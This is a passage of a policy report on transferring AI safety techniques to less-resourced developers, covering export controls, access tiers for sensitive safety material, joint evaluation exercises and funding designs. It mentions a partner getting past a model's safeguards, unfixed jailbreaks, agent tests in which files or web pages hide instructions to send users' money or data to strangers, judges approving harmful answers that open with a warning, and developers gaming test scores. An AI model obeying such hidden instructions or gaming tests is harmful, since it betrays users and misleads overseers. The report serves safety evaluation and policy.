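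The Commerce Department doesn't require licences for some biological information sent to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Kenya and Indonesia are not members. Separate rules for military technology require permission even for sharing with close allies. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exemption that would let approved organisations test models with foreign experts, subject to staff screening and audits. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to run such tests.

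Most help for adapters wouldn't touch these subjects. An engineer who teaches a Kenyan team to judge a chatbot's advice on breastfeeding is very unlikely to need a licence. But if a laboratory gives a sensitive test to 20 carefully chosen recipients and forbids them to pass it on, the test doesn't count as published, so the exemption doesn't apply. Limited sharing is often the safest option, but it can involve more paperwork than either publishing a test or keeping it secret.

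The rules on access to a running model are the least settled. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

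David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights or source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it. The department let Anthropic bring back Mythos for some users on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*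 (2026).

Even a short interruption matters for safety work. Chatham House notes that the order also cut off people in partner countries who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks. A foreign developer that used Fable 5 as the judge in its safety tests would have lost it without warning, perhaps days before a release. Recipients should therefore keep an open-weight model as a backup judge, even if it grades less well.

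*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangements that followed a June executive order as a de facto licensing system. The US government had still not published its framework in October, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, foreign institutes might be unable to test American models before release.

In November, the Commerce Department abolished its export category for model weights, which it had already stopped enforcing, and tightened the rules on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A safety test needs far fewer, but a data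 centre must add up the computing it provides to all its Chinese customers. The rule also restricts shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which could make computing more expensive for some regional-language developers.

### Six items and who should get them

A donor has three broad choices: release the item for anyone to download, give vetted access, or not share it. Under vetted access, the donor checks who the recipient is and limits how they can use the item, ideally by keeping it on the donor's own computers.

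The sorting below depends mainly on how much an item would help someone do serious harm, beyond what they could already find. It also depends on whether a recipient could benefit without having the item.

| Item | Access | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, with a new set of Swahili questions about medical advice | Open release | The questions reveal nothing dangerous, and local experts can correct them. The donor should hold some back so that developers can't train on all of them. |
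| Code for filtering dangerous documents out of training data | Open release | It limits what a model knows, and researchers have already published working versions. The removed documents stay private. |
| A finished classifier that blocks questions about chemical and biological weapons | Vetted access | Developers that run a service need it, but an attacker could practise on a copy. |
| An expert-written test of practical skills for making biological weapons, with answers | Vetted access, scores only | The answers are dangerous, and the donor can run the test for the developer. |
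| Details of a jailbreak that nobody has fixed | Vetted access for a limited time | Affected developers need the details to fix it. Publishing them immediately would help attackers first. |
| The detailed answers about weapons that a laboratory used to train its classifier | No transfer | A single leak would be serious and permanent, and recipients can use the finished classifier instead. |

The weapons classifier is the most debatable case. Many small teams would never apply for access, so open release might prevent more harm than it caused, even if it helped some attackers. But few adapters run models that could give useful help with such weapons, so most lose little by going without the classifier. If the donor starts with vetted access, it can also still publish the classifier later, whereas it could never take back a public release.

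The donor has to set a deadline for publishing the jailbreak. The developer of a closed model may need only days to fix it, but old copies of an open-weight model will stay vulnerable indefinitely. If the donor waited until every copy was safe, it would never publish, and independent researchers couldn't check whether the fix worked. Ninety days, a common limit for ordinary software flaws, would be a sensible starting point.

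Vetting can establish that a company exists and runs a real service, but not what its government will demand next year. It therefore does little for a donor worried about censorship if officials can order the company to hand over its filter. This matters less for the biological test because the company never receives the questions. Z.ai could have its next model tested before release without the donor having to trust it with the answers, although Z.ai would have to trust the donor with the model.

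## Who already spreads AI safety techniques?

Governments, companies and charities already share many safety techniques that carry little risk of misuse, such as test software and advice on testing models in several languages. Most of this material is free to download, though nobody seems to have counted how many less-resourced developers use it. Help from an experienced engineer is much scarcer than the material.

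### The evaluation network's joint tests

Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the evaluation network here. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it and made the UK coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

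The network's most practical work is its joint tests, in which members examine the same models and compare methods. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The teams met weekly, recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, and used both Inspect and Project Moonshot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The questions had little to do with safety, but the exercise let the teams see how much a score depends on how the test is run.

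A larger exercise in early 2025 did test safeguards. Members took 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, crime and jailbreaks, and translated all or part of the set into nine languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the prompts. Another model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades.

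Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Results in other languages were generally within 10–15% of those in English. Yong, Menghini and Bach found a much larger gap in GPT-4, but they tested languages with less training text and used a stricter measure. In the 2026 tests, protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably.

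The more lasting result is that the automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Its usual mistake was to approve answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. A small team that relied on such a judge would overestimate its model's safety.

Translation caused problems too. Canada's reviewers found that one Cantonese question treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped to copy it there would have done nothing wrong.

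In July 2025 the network tested agents. The UK led the part on hacking, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, which used 156 tasks in nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for a large closed model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one.

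Those rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks because they couldn't carry them out. The automated judges did worse than they had on ordinary conversation. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In one case, the judges treated moving money out of stolen accounts as an innocent request.

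In November 2026, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for later joint tests published by the network and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The models have changed a great deal since July 2025, so only the advice on method is still useful.

### How much of this reaches developers?

The network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to choose an existing test, compare models fairly, bring out a model's best performance and find faults in a test run. It recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a sample of answers, a step the joint tests had shown to be necessary. The guide is meant for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and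 Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

A small developer could follow most of this advice, but the guide doesn't cover how to write a new test, interpret the results, test safeguards or test agents. The hypothetical health-assistant company would need to do at least the first three. NAAIMES also leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing still counts as good practice, which matters to teams with little money.

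Small teams may get more from a short paper by France's evaluation institute on testing with limited resources. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French paper's advice, which is to identify the decision the test will inform, then start with light tests to find out whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

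Developers can also reuse the joint tests. The questions from the 2025 language exercise are in Project Moonshot's public repository, so any team can run them. However, Vij and colleagues didn't name the models in the results. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm in Swahili, but a Kenyan company choosing between them couldn't find out which did better.

Only government bodies belong to the network. Companies and charities came to the Seoul meeting, but most adapters will know the network only through its documents, if at all.

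### Free tools and free credits

Laboratories and non-profits reach developers more directly. Anyone can download Petri, gpt-oss-safeguard and the UK institute's Inspect. The donors pay for the software from their own budgets, and recipients pay for computing and for someone to run the tools.

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a non-profit that makes free safety software for organisations that can't afford to build their own. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with support from OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, and announced that it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. That averages a little under $7 million a year, about two-thirds of the CTCN's annual income.

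One of ROOST's tools, Osprey, came from Discord and lets a company write rules that flag suspicious activity on its service. Another, Coop, helps staff review what the rules flag. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard and set up a community where users of such models can share their experiences. These tools suit social networks and games best, so the makers of a health chatbot would have to adapt them. They would still need to hire reviewers.

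Download counts are a poor measure of whether these efforts work, because a company may download a filter and never switch it on, or run a test and ignore the result. Apollo Research's switch to Inspect shows that specialists value the software, but these users need the least help.

Companies also give researchers free credits for model access or computing power. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects, most of which measured ability or reviewed existing work rather than testing safety. OpenAI gave credits to Uhura, a set of tests by the African research community Masakhane. The South African company Lelapa AI used free Microsoft credits to access eight graphics chips. Another project, IrokoBench, combined five short-term sources of support.

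None of the five projects that benchmarked models had documented access to computing beyond its current work. A team in that position can publish a good test but may be unable to run it on the next model a few months later.

Computing can cost very little. Uganda's Sunbird AI used about 20 GPU-hours for one study, or $60 at the price assumed earlier. Lack of computing also isn't always the obstacle. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans ran on one consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but Adan and colleagues found African institutions had no part in designing the evaluation or analysing the results. Computing credits would not have changed that, but training and a real role in the work might have.

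### The UN and India's summit

Delegates from 170 countries came to Geneva in July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety discussions with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. They want the UN to draw up a common safety baseline from existing standards and to give its scientific panel a formal way to inform the next dialogue in May 2027.

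A meeting like this passes on very little technique, but it gives governments outside the evaluation network a chance to say what they need. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also call for a trust fund, similar to the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, so that poorer governments and researchers can take part. The fund would pay for people to attend meetings, but not for longer technical help such as an engineer for three months.

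UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. In February 2026 he gave its target as $3 billion, about 300 times the CTCN's yearly income. The money is meant for skills, data and affordable computing, so safety would have to compete with other uses. The UN panel's brief on capacity-building at least names one specific thing to buy, evaluation sets written with native speakers. But the fund would depend on voluntary contributions, which have worked badly for the CTCN.

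Guterres announced that target at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, backed the summit's declaration, which includes a plan for a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice. The collection could save small teams a lot of searching, but its links will stop working unless someone maintains it. The declaration is voluntary and doesn't provide a budget.

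The summit's company commitments may matter more. Leading laboratories and Indian developers such as Sarvam promised to improve evaluations across languages and cultures, and to publish anonymised data on how people use AI. Regional-language developers lack good tests in their languages, and the laboratories can easily afford to provide them. But, as with the Seoul commitments, companies face no penalty for breaking these promises.

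### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia and Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Kenya was one of the signatories, so it takes part in both the Chinese and the mainly Western efforts.

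According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the organisation's broad purposes include wider access to AI, international cooperation, and safe and trustworthy AI. Its functions include training, aligning technical standards, supporting open-source AI, and running a platform that matches countries that need something with countries that can supply it. The platform could handle safety tests and filters, or it could just as easily concentrate on selling data centres, because the agreement doesn't specify which.

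On paper, the funding is more secure than the CTCN's. Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The organisation may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, and earn revenue from projects. A council of member states will make decisions, and a secretariat will presumably do the daily work.

The agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it. Magliveras worries that this could leave a handful of members in charge, since two of the three would be enough to hold a meeting. China ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reports that China was the first to ratify among the founding members, who by then numbered 38, and that the organisation was still preparing to become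 fully operational.

Chinese President Xi Jinping has also offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about seven for each of roughly 150 developing countries. The CTCN trained three times that yearly total in 2025, though mostly at large events. China's places could achieve more if they were on long, practical courses and some of those courses taught safety testing.

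### Staff and money

Some institutes are well funded. The UK's has reported funding of £66 million a year, which helps explain why Inspect is so well maintained, and Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power for evaluation. The network doesn't appear to have a common budget to even out these differences.

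| Channel | What it passes on | Main recipients | Staff and money | Measure of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network | Test methods, translated questions, a guide | Member governments and outside evaluators | Members' own staff; no apparent common budget | None published |
| Tools from laboratories and institutes | Test software, filters, ready-made policies | Anyone who can program | Donors' own budgets | Downloads and some named users |
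| ROOST | Software for flagging and reviewing misuse | Online services | More than $27 million for four years | No overall count |
| Free credits | Temporary access to models and chips | Selected researchers | Company budgets; support expires | Published studies |
| UN Global Dialogue | Policy discussion | Governments, companies, charities | No fund for technical help | Attendance |
| India's summit | A planned collection of tools; promised multilingual tests | Potentially anyone | Voluntary | None so far |
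| WAICO | Planned training and matching of needs with suppliers | Member states | Member contributions planned; not fully operational | Too early |

The ozone fund had money to send engineers to refrigerator factories, but none of these channels seems to have money to send engineers to less-resourced developers. A team in Nairobi or Jakarta that can't tell whether its automated judge is wrong has no such engineers to call, only volunteers who answer questions online.

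### Do rich countries set the agenda?

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) lists seven main international AI governance initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. At the end of 2024, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them. Only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, took part in all seven.

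The G7 result is less striking than it sounds because one of the seven is a statement by G7 leaders, so hardly any other country could have belonged to all of them. The 118 is a better measure of exclusion, although it is out of date, since 170 countries attended the Geneva dialogue. Signing a declaration doesn't teach anyone to test a model, but countries that are absent when others decide which risks matter may later find that the free tests don't cover the risks they face.

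Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres made a similar complaint in Shanghai, where he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". Adan and colleagues give a more detailed example from the evaluation network. They found that in its three joint tests, the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya began by reviewing answers in Swahili. In the test of agents, it wrote ten tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, about 6% of the tasks in Singapore's part. But Singapore ran those ten tasks and scored them by its own rules.

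This matters because the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India isn't a member, and Kenya had no documented control over the judges, so the people best able to notice the errors had little power to correct them.

One reply is that small groups get more done. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that many overlapping groups can adapt as the technology changes, and that a failure in one doesn't stop the rest. Countries with similar interests can also cooperate more deeply than they could in a body that includes everyone, which has to settle for what every member accepts. Kerry and colleagues still want poorer countries to have more say, particularly in the bodies that write technical standards.

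National wealth doesn't fully explain who does what in the network, either. Canada is rich, but it also has no documented record of running models in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. The division of work also shifted in Kenya's favour between the second and third exercises.

The reply is convincing about speed but doesn't justify keeping the same countries in charge of every test, since ten members can easily take turns. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Kenya could, for example, lead the next test on fraud, with a grant for computing and help from a Singaporean engineer. That would teach its staff more than reviewing another few hundred answers, and would probably produce a better test of Swahili.

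### How rivalry limits what is on offer

China isn't in the evaluation network, and the United States didn't sign the Shanghai agreement. Even within the network, members have their own interests. The United States didn't take part in the 2025 test of agents, and CAISI said in February 2026 that it would keep advocating in the network for both US interests and rigorous measurement. Other governments no doubt promote their own interests too, though perhaps less openly.

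The two sides also offer different things to everyone else. On 17 June 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join the planned organisation, and China was offering models cheaply or free. On the same day, G7 leaders ended a summit in France where they had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models, according to Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*. Five days earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so foreign developers had good reason to doubt that such access would last.

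Neither the Chinese nor the American offer is much of a safety programme. A regional developer might sensibly prefer the Chinese one, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model and the developer can adapt it to its own language. But the developer would usually get weaker built-in protection, judging by the tests described earlier, and would have to supply its own filters and monitoring. A trusted partner of the United States would get better protection, but the American company would control it, and the partner would learn little about how to build its own.

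The worst dispute is over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models.

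In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, but using it can still break a contract. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

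Distillation matters for safety because building a safeguard can look very similar to it. A team in Nairobi that used Anthropic's method to build a Swahili filter might need to send a strong American model tens of thousands of requests, many about dangerous subjects. A laboratory looking for distillation could easily mistake the team for a competitor or a criminal and close its account. Laboratories could avoid some of these mistakes by registering safety projects in advance, but someone would have to check the applications.

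The accusation also makes personal contact less likely where it would help most. An American laboratory is unlikely to send an engineer to Moonshot AI while the US government accuses that company of taking American models' outputs. Joint research on removing hacking skills from open-weight models would therefore probably have to go through universities or a neutral country.

Kenya is in an unusually good position to work with both sides. Its institute could run the evaluation network's published Swahili questions on the Chinese models that Kenyan companies use, and send the results to their developers in Beijing and Hangzhou. The institute already has the staff and language skills, but it would need reliable access to computing power.

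## Which institutional design fits AI safety?

Small teams mostly need engineers' time and tests in their own languages. The open-weight laboratories need dangerous-capability tests that cannot be published safely, and a reason to act on the results. No single institution is likely to supply all of this. Visiting engineers and a shared testing service seem the most promising designs, especially if existing government institutes run them and free tools do the routine work. A centre modelled closely on the CTCN would be a poor fit because it would be slow and deal with governments rather than developers.

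### How AI safety differs from clean technology

Cheap copying makes AI safety techniques easier to spread than clean technology, but most of the other differences make transfer harder.

| | Clean technology | AI safety techniques | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Every factory needs its own equipment | Another copy of a test or filter costs almost nothing | Helps |
| Speed of change | Equipment lasts for years | Developers release new models every few months | Mostly hinders |
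| Who owns the knowledge | Many competing suppliers, though some guard their designs | Basic methods are public, but a few laboratories hold the newest ones | Mixed |
| Recipient | Mostly firms, which UN bodies reach through governments | Firms, universities and small teams, some of them in rich countries | Hinders a body that works through governments |
| Measure of success | Often tonnes of a chemical or gas | Test scores, which developers can inflate or misread | Hinders |
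| Recipient's gain | Often cheaper power or continued access to a market | Some protection for its own users, but much of the benefit goes to strangers | Hinders |

UNCTAD points out that companies can replicate AI and deploy it almost anywhere, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A safety filter could in principle spread as fast, but local-language tests and engineers' time would remain scarce.

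Developing countries benefited from adopting substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals late. A small AI developer gains less by waiting, because a filter trained on old attacks may not stop new ones. But frequent releases give AI developers more chances to adopt better methods. The hypothetical health-assistant company can do so six times a year, while a factory that has just bought a production line will probably keep it for years.

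Much of the knowledge has moved into companies. In North America, the share of new AI-related PhD holders working in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020, according to UNCTAD, but company researchers contributed only 3.8% of academic papers on AI in 2023. Companies share more than that 3.8% reflects, since they also publish tools such as Petri and gpt-oss-safeguard outside academic journals. Even so, a transfer programme probably can't rely on universities alone for teachers.

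What developers gain from adopting a safety technique probably matters most, because making a technique easy to copy achieves little if nobody wants it. Paying developers for good test scores could give them a reason to adopt safety techniques, but they could train their models on the test instead, much as some factories gamed the Clean Development Mechanism.

### UNCTAD's centre

In March 2025, UNCTAD proposed an AI centre and network, modelled on the CTCN, to coordinate technical assistance to developing countries and help them build skills. UNCTAD argues that free data and code are useful only to people who know statistics, programming and the relevant subject, and that these people are concentrated in technology companies and rich countries. Many recipients have limited ability to absorb new technology, so they need help that fits local conditions. Such help could also reduce misuse caused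 by inexperience.

UNCTAD separately proposed a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Member countries could spread the computers over several sites, which is difficult with a particle accelerator. The facility would supply computing power, and the centre would supply advice and training.

The argument about skills fits the evidence on AI safety well, since salaries cost far more than computing in the hypothetical safety budget. But the proposal covers AI in general, so the centre would have to divide its attention between safety and applications such as crop forecasts and medical scans. UNCTAD also describes the CTCN's services without assessing how well they have worked.

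UNCTAD's later paper *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025) does not include the idea in its recommendations, which favour technical assistance, training and open-source tools. The paper is mainly about scientific research, so the omission doesn't show that UNCTAD has changed its position.

### Two proposals from Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues described several possible institutions in 2023, two of which are relevant here. One, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to people the market serves poorly. Private companies may neglect languages with few speakers, charge too much, or restrict access to their models to protect trade secrets. Countries could pool money to overcome these problems, and the Collaborative could offer its technology to governments that agree to regulate AI responsibly.

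The Collaborative would mainly spread models, and Ho and colleagues doubt that it could share the most powerful ones widely without spreading their dangers. The purchasing approach it draws on may be more useful for safety. Gavi, an international vaccine partnership, negotiates bulk contracts and commits in advance to buying vaccines. Donors could similarly promise to buy a Swahili filter that passes an agreed test, which would give companies a reason to develop one.

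Pooling resources has since been proposed for a different purpose. A memo published by Uppsala University (2026) argues that mid-sized economies should combine their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own, so that they don't depend on foreign states that could restrict access. Such a partnership would need safety techniques itself, but it wouldn't necessarily share them with others.

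The other institution in the 2023 paper is the AI Safety Project, a large research collaboration modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power, engineers and access to advanced models. The case for it is that safety research is a public good, which companies and countries may underfund.

This proposal suits the open-weight laboratories better than small teams. Researchers could, for example, look for ways to remove a model's hacking skills without harming its coding ability. But the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models. Those companies might also refuse access to their models for fear that researchers would copy them. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both a company and the project. They also note that researchers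 can develop tests with ordinary API access and study the inner workings of older, less sensitive models.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew these obstacles well. But their employers also had an interest in who gets access to advanced models.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call and Komaitis's reply

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal for stronger controls on the most advanced AI models. The version in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is signed by leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and by the president of the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that 26 countries had joined, not including the United States or China.

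The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

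The request for trusted evaluation in every region comes closest to technology transfer, but it has no budget or deadline. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies later pledged, on 9 November, to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

The internet policy specialist Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but has doubts about a central institution. He argues that too few organisations can test advanced models independently, so governments risk depending on companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. A new global body wouldn't by itself fix that shortage, so he would rather build up many national and regional institutes and connect them.

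Komaitis bases this on the history of the internet. Separate organisations write its technical standards and coordinate its addresses, and none runs the whole network. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was poorly coordinated. Countries, companies and universities then set up their own emergency teams. In 1990 they created FIRST, a forum where these teams could exchange information without taking orders from a central authority.

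For AI, Komaitis wants institutes to use common standards so that tests in London and Nairobi can be compared. An accreditation scheme would check that an institute has the skills and security to handle advanced models, and accredited institutes could then get controlled access to them. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. The evaluation network's difficulties with Swahili and Telugu support this.

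The internet comparison is weaker on incentives. Network operators had to follow common standards to exchange traffic, and the worm had disrupted their own systems. An AI developer can ignore an institute's tests and still sell its product. Komaitis's network would also help governments more directly than developers, although a team in Nairobi could more easily get help from an institute in the same city.

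His argument about speed is persuasive. Ho and colleagues considered a similar standards body in 2023 and warned that international standard-setting tends to be slow and that a leading model can be outdated within a year. Existing institutes could start sharing more tests now, while governments negotiate over a new institution.

### An assistance centre

An assistance centre would help a team that doesn't know which tests it needs or whom to ask. A developer would describe its product, and the centre would send an expert or pay a local organisation to help. This is the part of the CTCN that UNCTAD wants to copy.

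CTCN plans to spend $5.4 million on 30 assistance projects in 2026, an average of $180,000 each, and has raised its limit per request to $300,000. At the salary assumed earlier, $180,000 would pay a safety engineer for 18 months.

The most likely failure is that help would arrive after the developer had replaced the model. If only governments could apply, the centre might also spend its time on national AI strategies while small teams still had no filters. Its funding would be fragile if it followed the CTCN's example. Governments' voluntary contributions made up $101.1 million of the $132.8 million that the CTCN had secured by September 2025 (CTCN, 2025). More money wouldn't necessarily fix the delays, since the CTCN spent only about 80% of its planned budget in 2025 (CTCN, 2026).

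Developers should apply directly and get an answer within about two weeks. Staff could manage dual use fairly easily because they would see each request and could refuse help with, say, monitoring software for a government that jails its critics. The CTCN's rule that governments must submit requests would weaken this protection, because officials could submit projects that staff ought to refuse.

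### A fund for incremental costs

A fund modelled on the Multilateral Fund would help developers that are willing to do safety work but can't afford it. The hypothetical 20-person developer would need $191,393 a year. The table below multiplies this by three numbers of recipients, from a pilot to a worldwide programme. The recipient numbers are assumptions, because nobody seems to have counted how many developers would qualify.

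UN agencies also charge for administration. CTCN's *Financial Overview* (2026) lists support costs equal to about 9% of the centre's other spending in 2025, and UNIDO added 13% to the cost of converting the Gacol refrigerator factory. The table uses UNIDO's 13% rate.

| Recipients | Grants per year | Total with overheads | Compared with the CTCN's $10 million a year | Compared with the Multilateral Fund's $322 million a year |
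|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $19.1 million | $21.6 million | 2.2 times | 7% |
| 500 | $95.7 million | $108.1 million | 11 times | 34% |
| 2,000 | $382.8 million | $432.5 million | 43 times | 134% |

A budget the size of the CTCN's would support only about 46 developers. A fund for 2,000 developers would cost $432.5 million, a third more than the ozone fund, but the industry could easily afford it. UNCTAD cites an estimate that companies worldwide spent over $340 billion on AI in 2021, and the fund would cost about 0.13% of that.

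If five teams shared each safety engineer, the total cost for 500 teams would fall from $108.1 million to $53.9 million. The engineers would have less time for each team, but they would see the same problems repeatedly and could reuse their solutions.

The ozone precedent fits badly in one respect. Gacol mainly needed equipment it would buy once, but most of the AI safety budget is salaries, which the AI company must pay every year. The company could dismiss the safety engineer as soon as the grant ended. It could also give an existing programmer that title and claim the salary, so the fund might pay for work that would have happened anyway. One-off costs, such as writing local-language tests, are easier to check, and their results stay useful after the grant ends.

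Dual use is a smaller problem for a fund than for a body that shares tests, because providing money doesn't reveal dangerous knowledge. The fund would still need a list of eligible costs, like the Multilateral Fund's. For example, it could pay for a filter for medical advice but not for software that stores users' political opinions.

### A shared testing service

A shared service would run tests that small developers can't afford or that donors can't safely publish. A developer would give the service access to its model and receive the scores and an explanation of the main faults. Singapore did something similar when it ran models for other members of the evaluation network. TÜV's inspections of converted refrigerator factories are another precedent.

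This design handles dual use best. The test questions stay with the service, and most tests need only API access, so a developer doesn't have to hand over its model's weights. But testing what an attacker could do by retraining an unreleased model would require the weights, and a service that stored many companies' weights would attract thieves.

The testing service would most likely fail because the developers of the most dangerous models would stay away. They may fear a leak, a delay or an embarrassing score. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the service can test the model without the developer's permission. It could download and test every popular open-weight model and publish the results, much as air-monitoring stations exposed the illegal production of CFC-11. CAISI has already tested Chinese models from their published weights.

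Tests after release come too late to keep a dangerous model off the internet. They would still help a hospital or a team adapting a model choose a safer base model, and a developer could lose customers after a bad result. The service could also test popular fine-tuned versions.

A pass could give buyers false confidence, particularly if they treated it as a permanent certificate. The service should therefore state which version and languages it tested and withdraw the result when the developer changes the model.

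### Engineer exchanges

Visits are the most direct way to pass on tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer might spend three months reading transcripts with a team and checking where the automated judge makes mistakes. UNIDO's refrigerator consultants and Chinese specialists' long visits to American nuclear laboratories show that this can work in very different fields.

If three months of an engineer's time costs $30,000 and travel and housing cost $10,000, then 200 visits would cost $8 million, or about $9 million with overheads. That is slightly less than the CTCN received in 2025. The programme would need 50 full-time engineers, who would probably be harder to find than the money because leading laboratories pay well and have plenty of work for their safety staff. The laboratories might lend engineers for a few months if the engineers returned with local-language tests that the laboratories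 could use.

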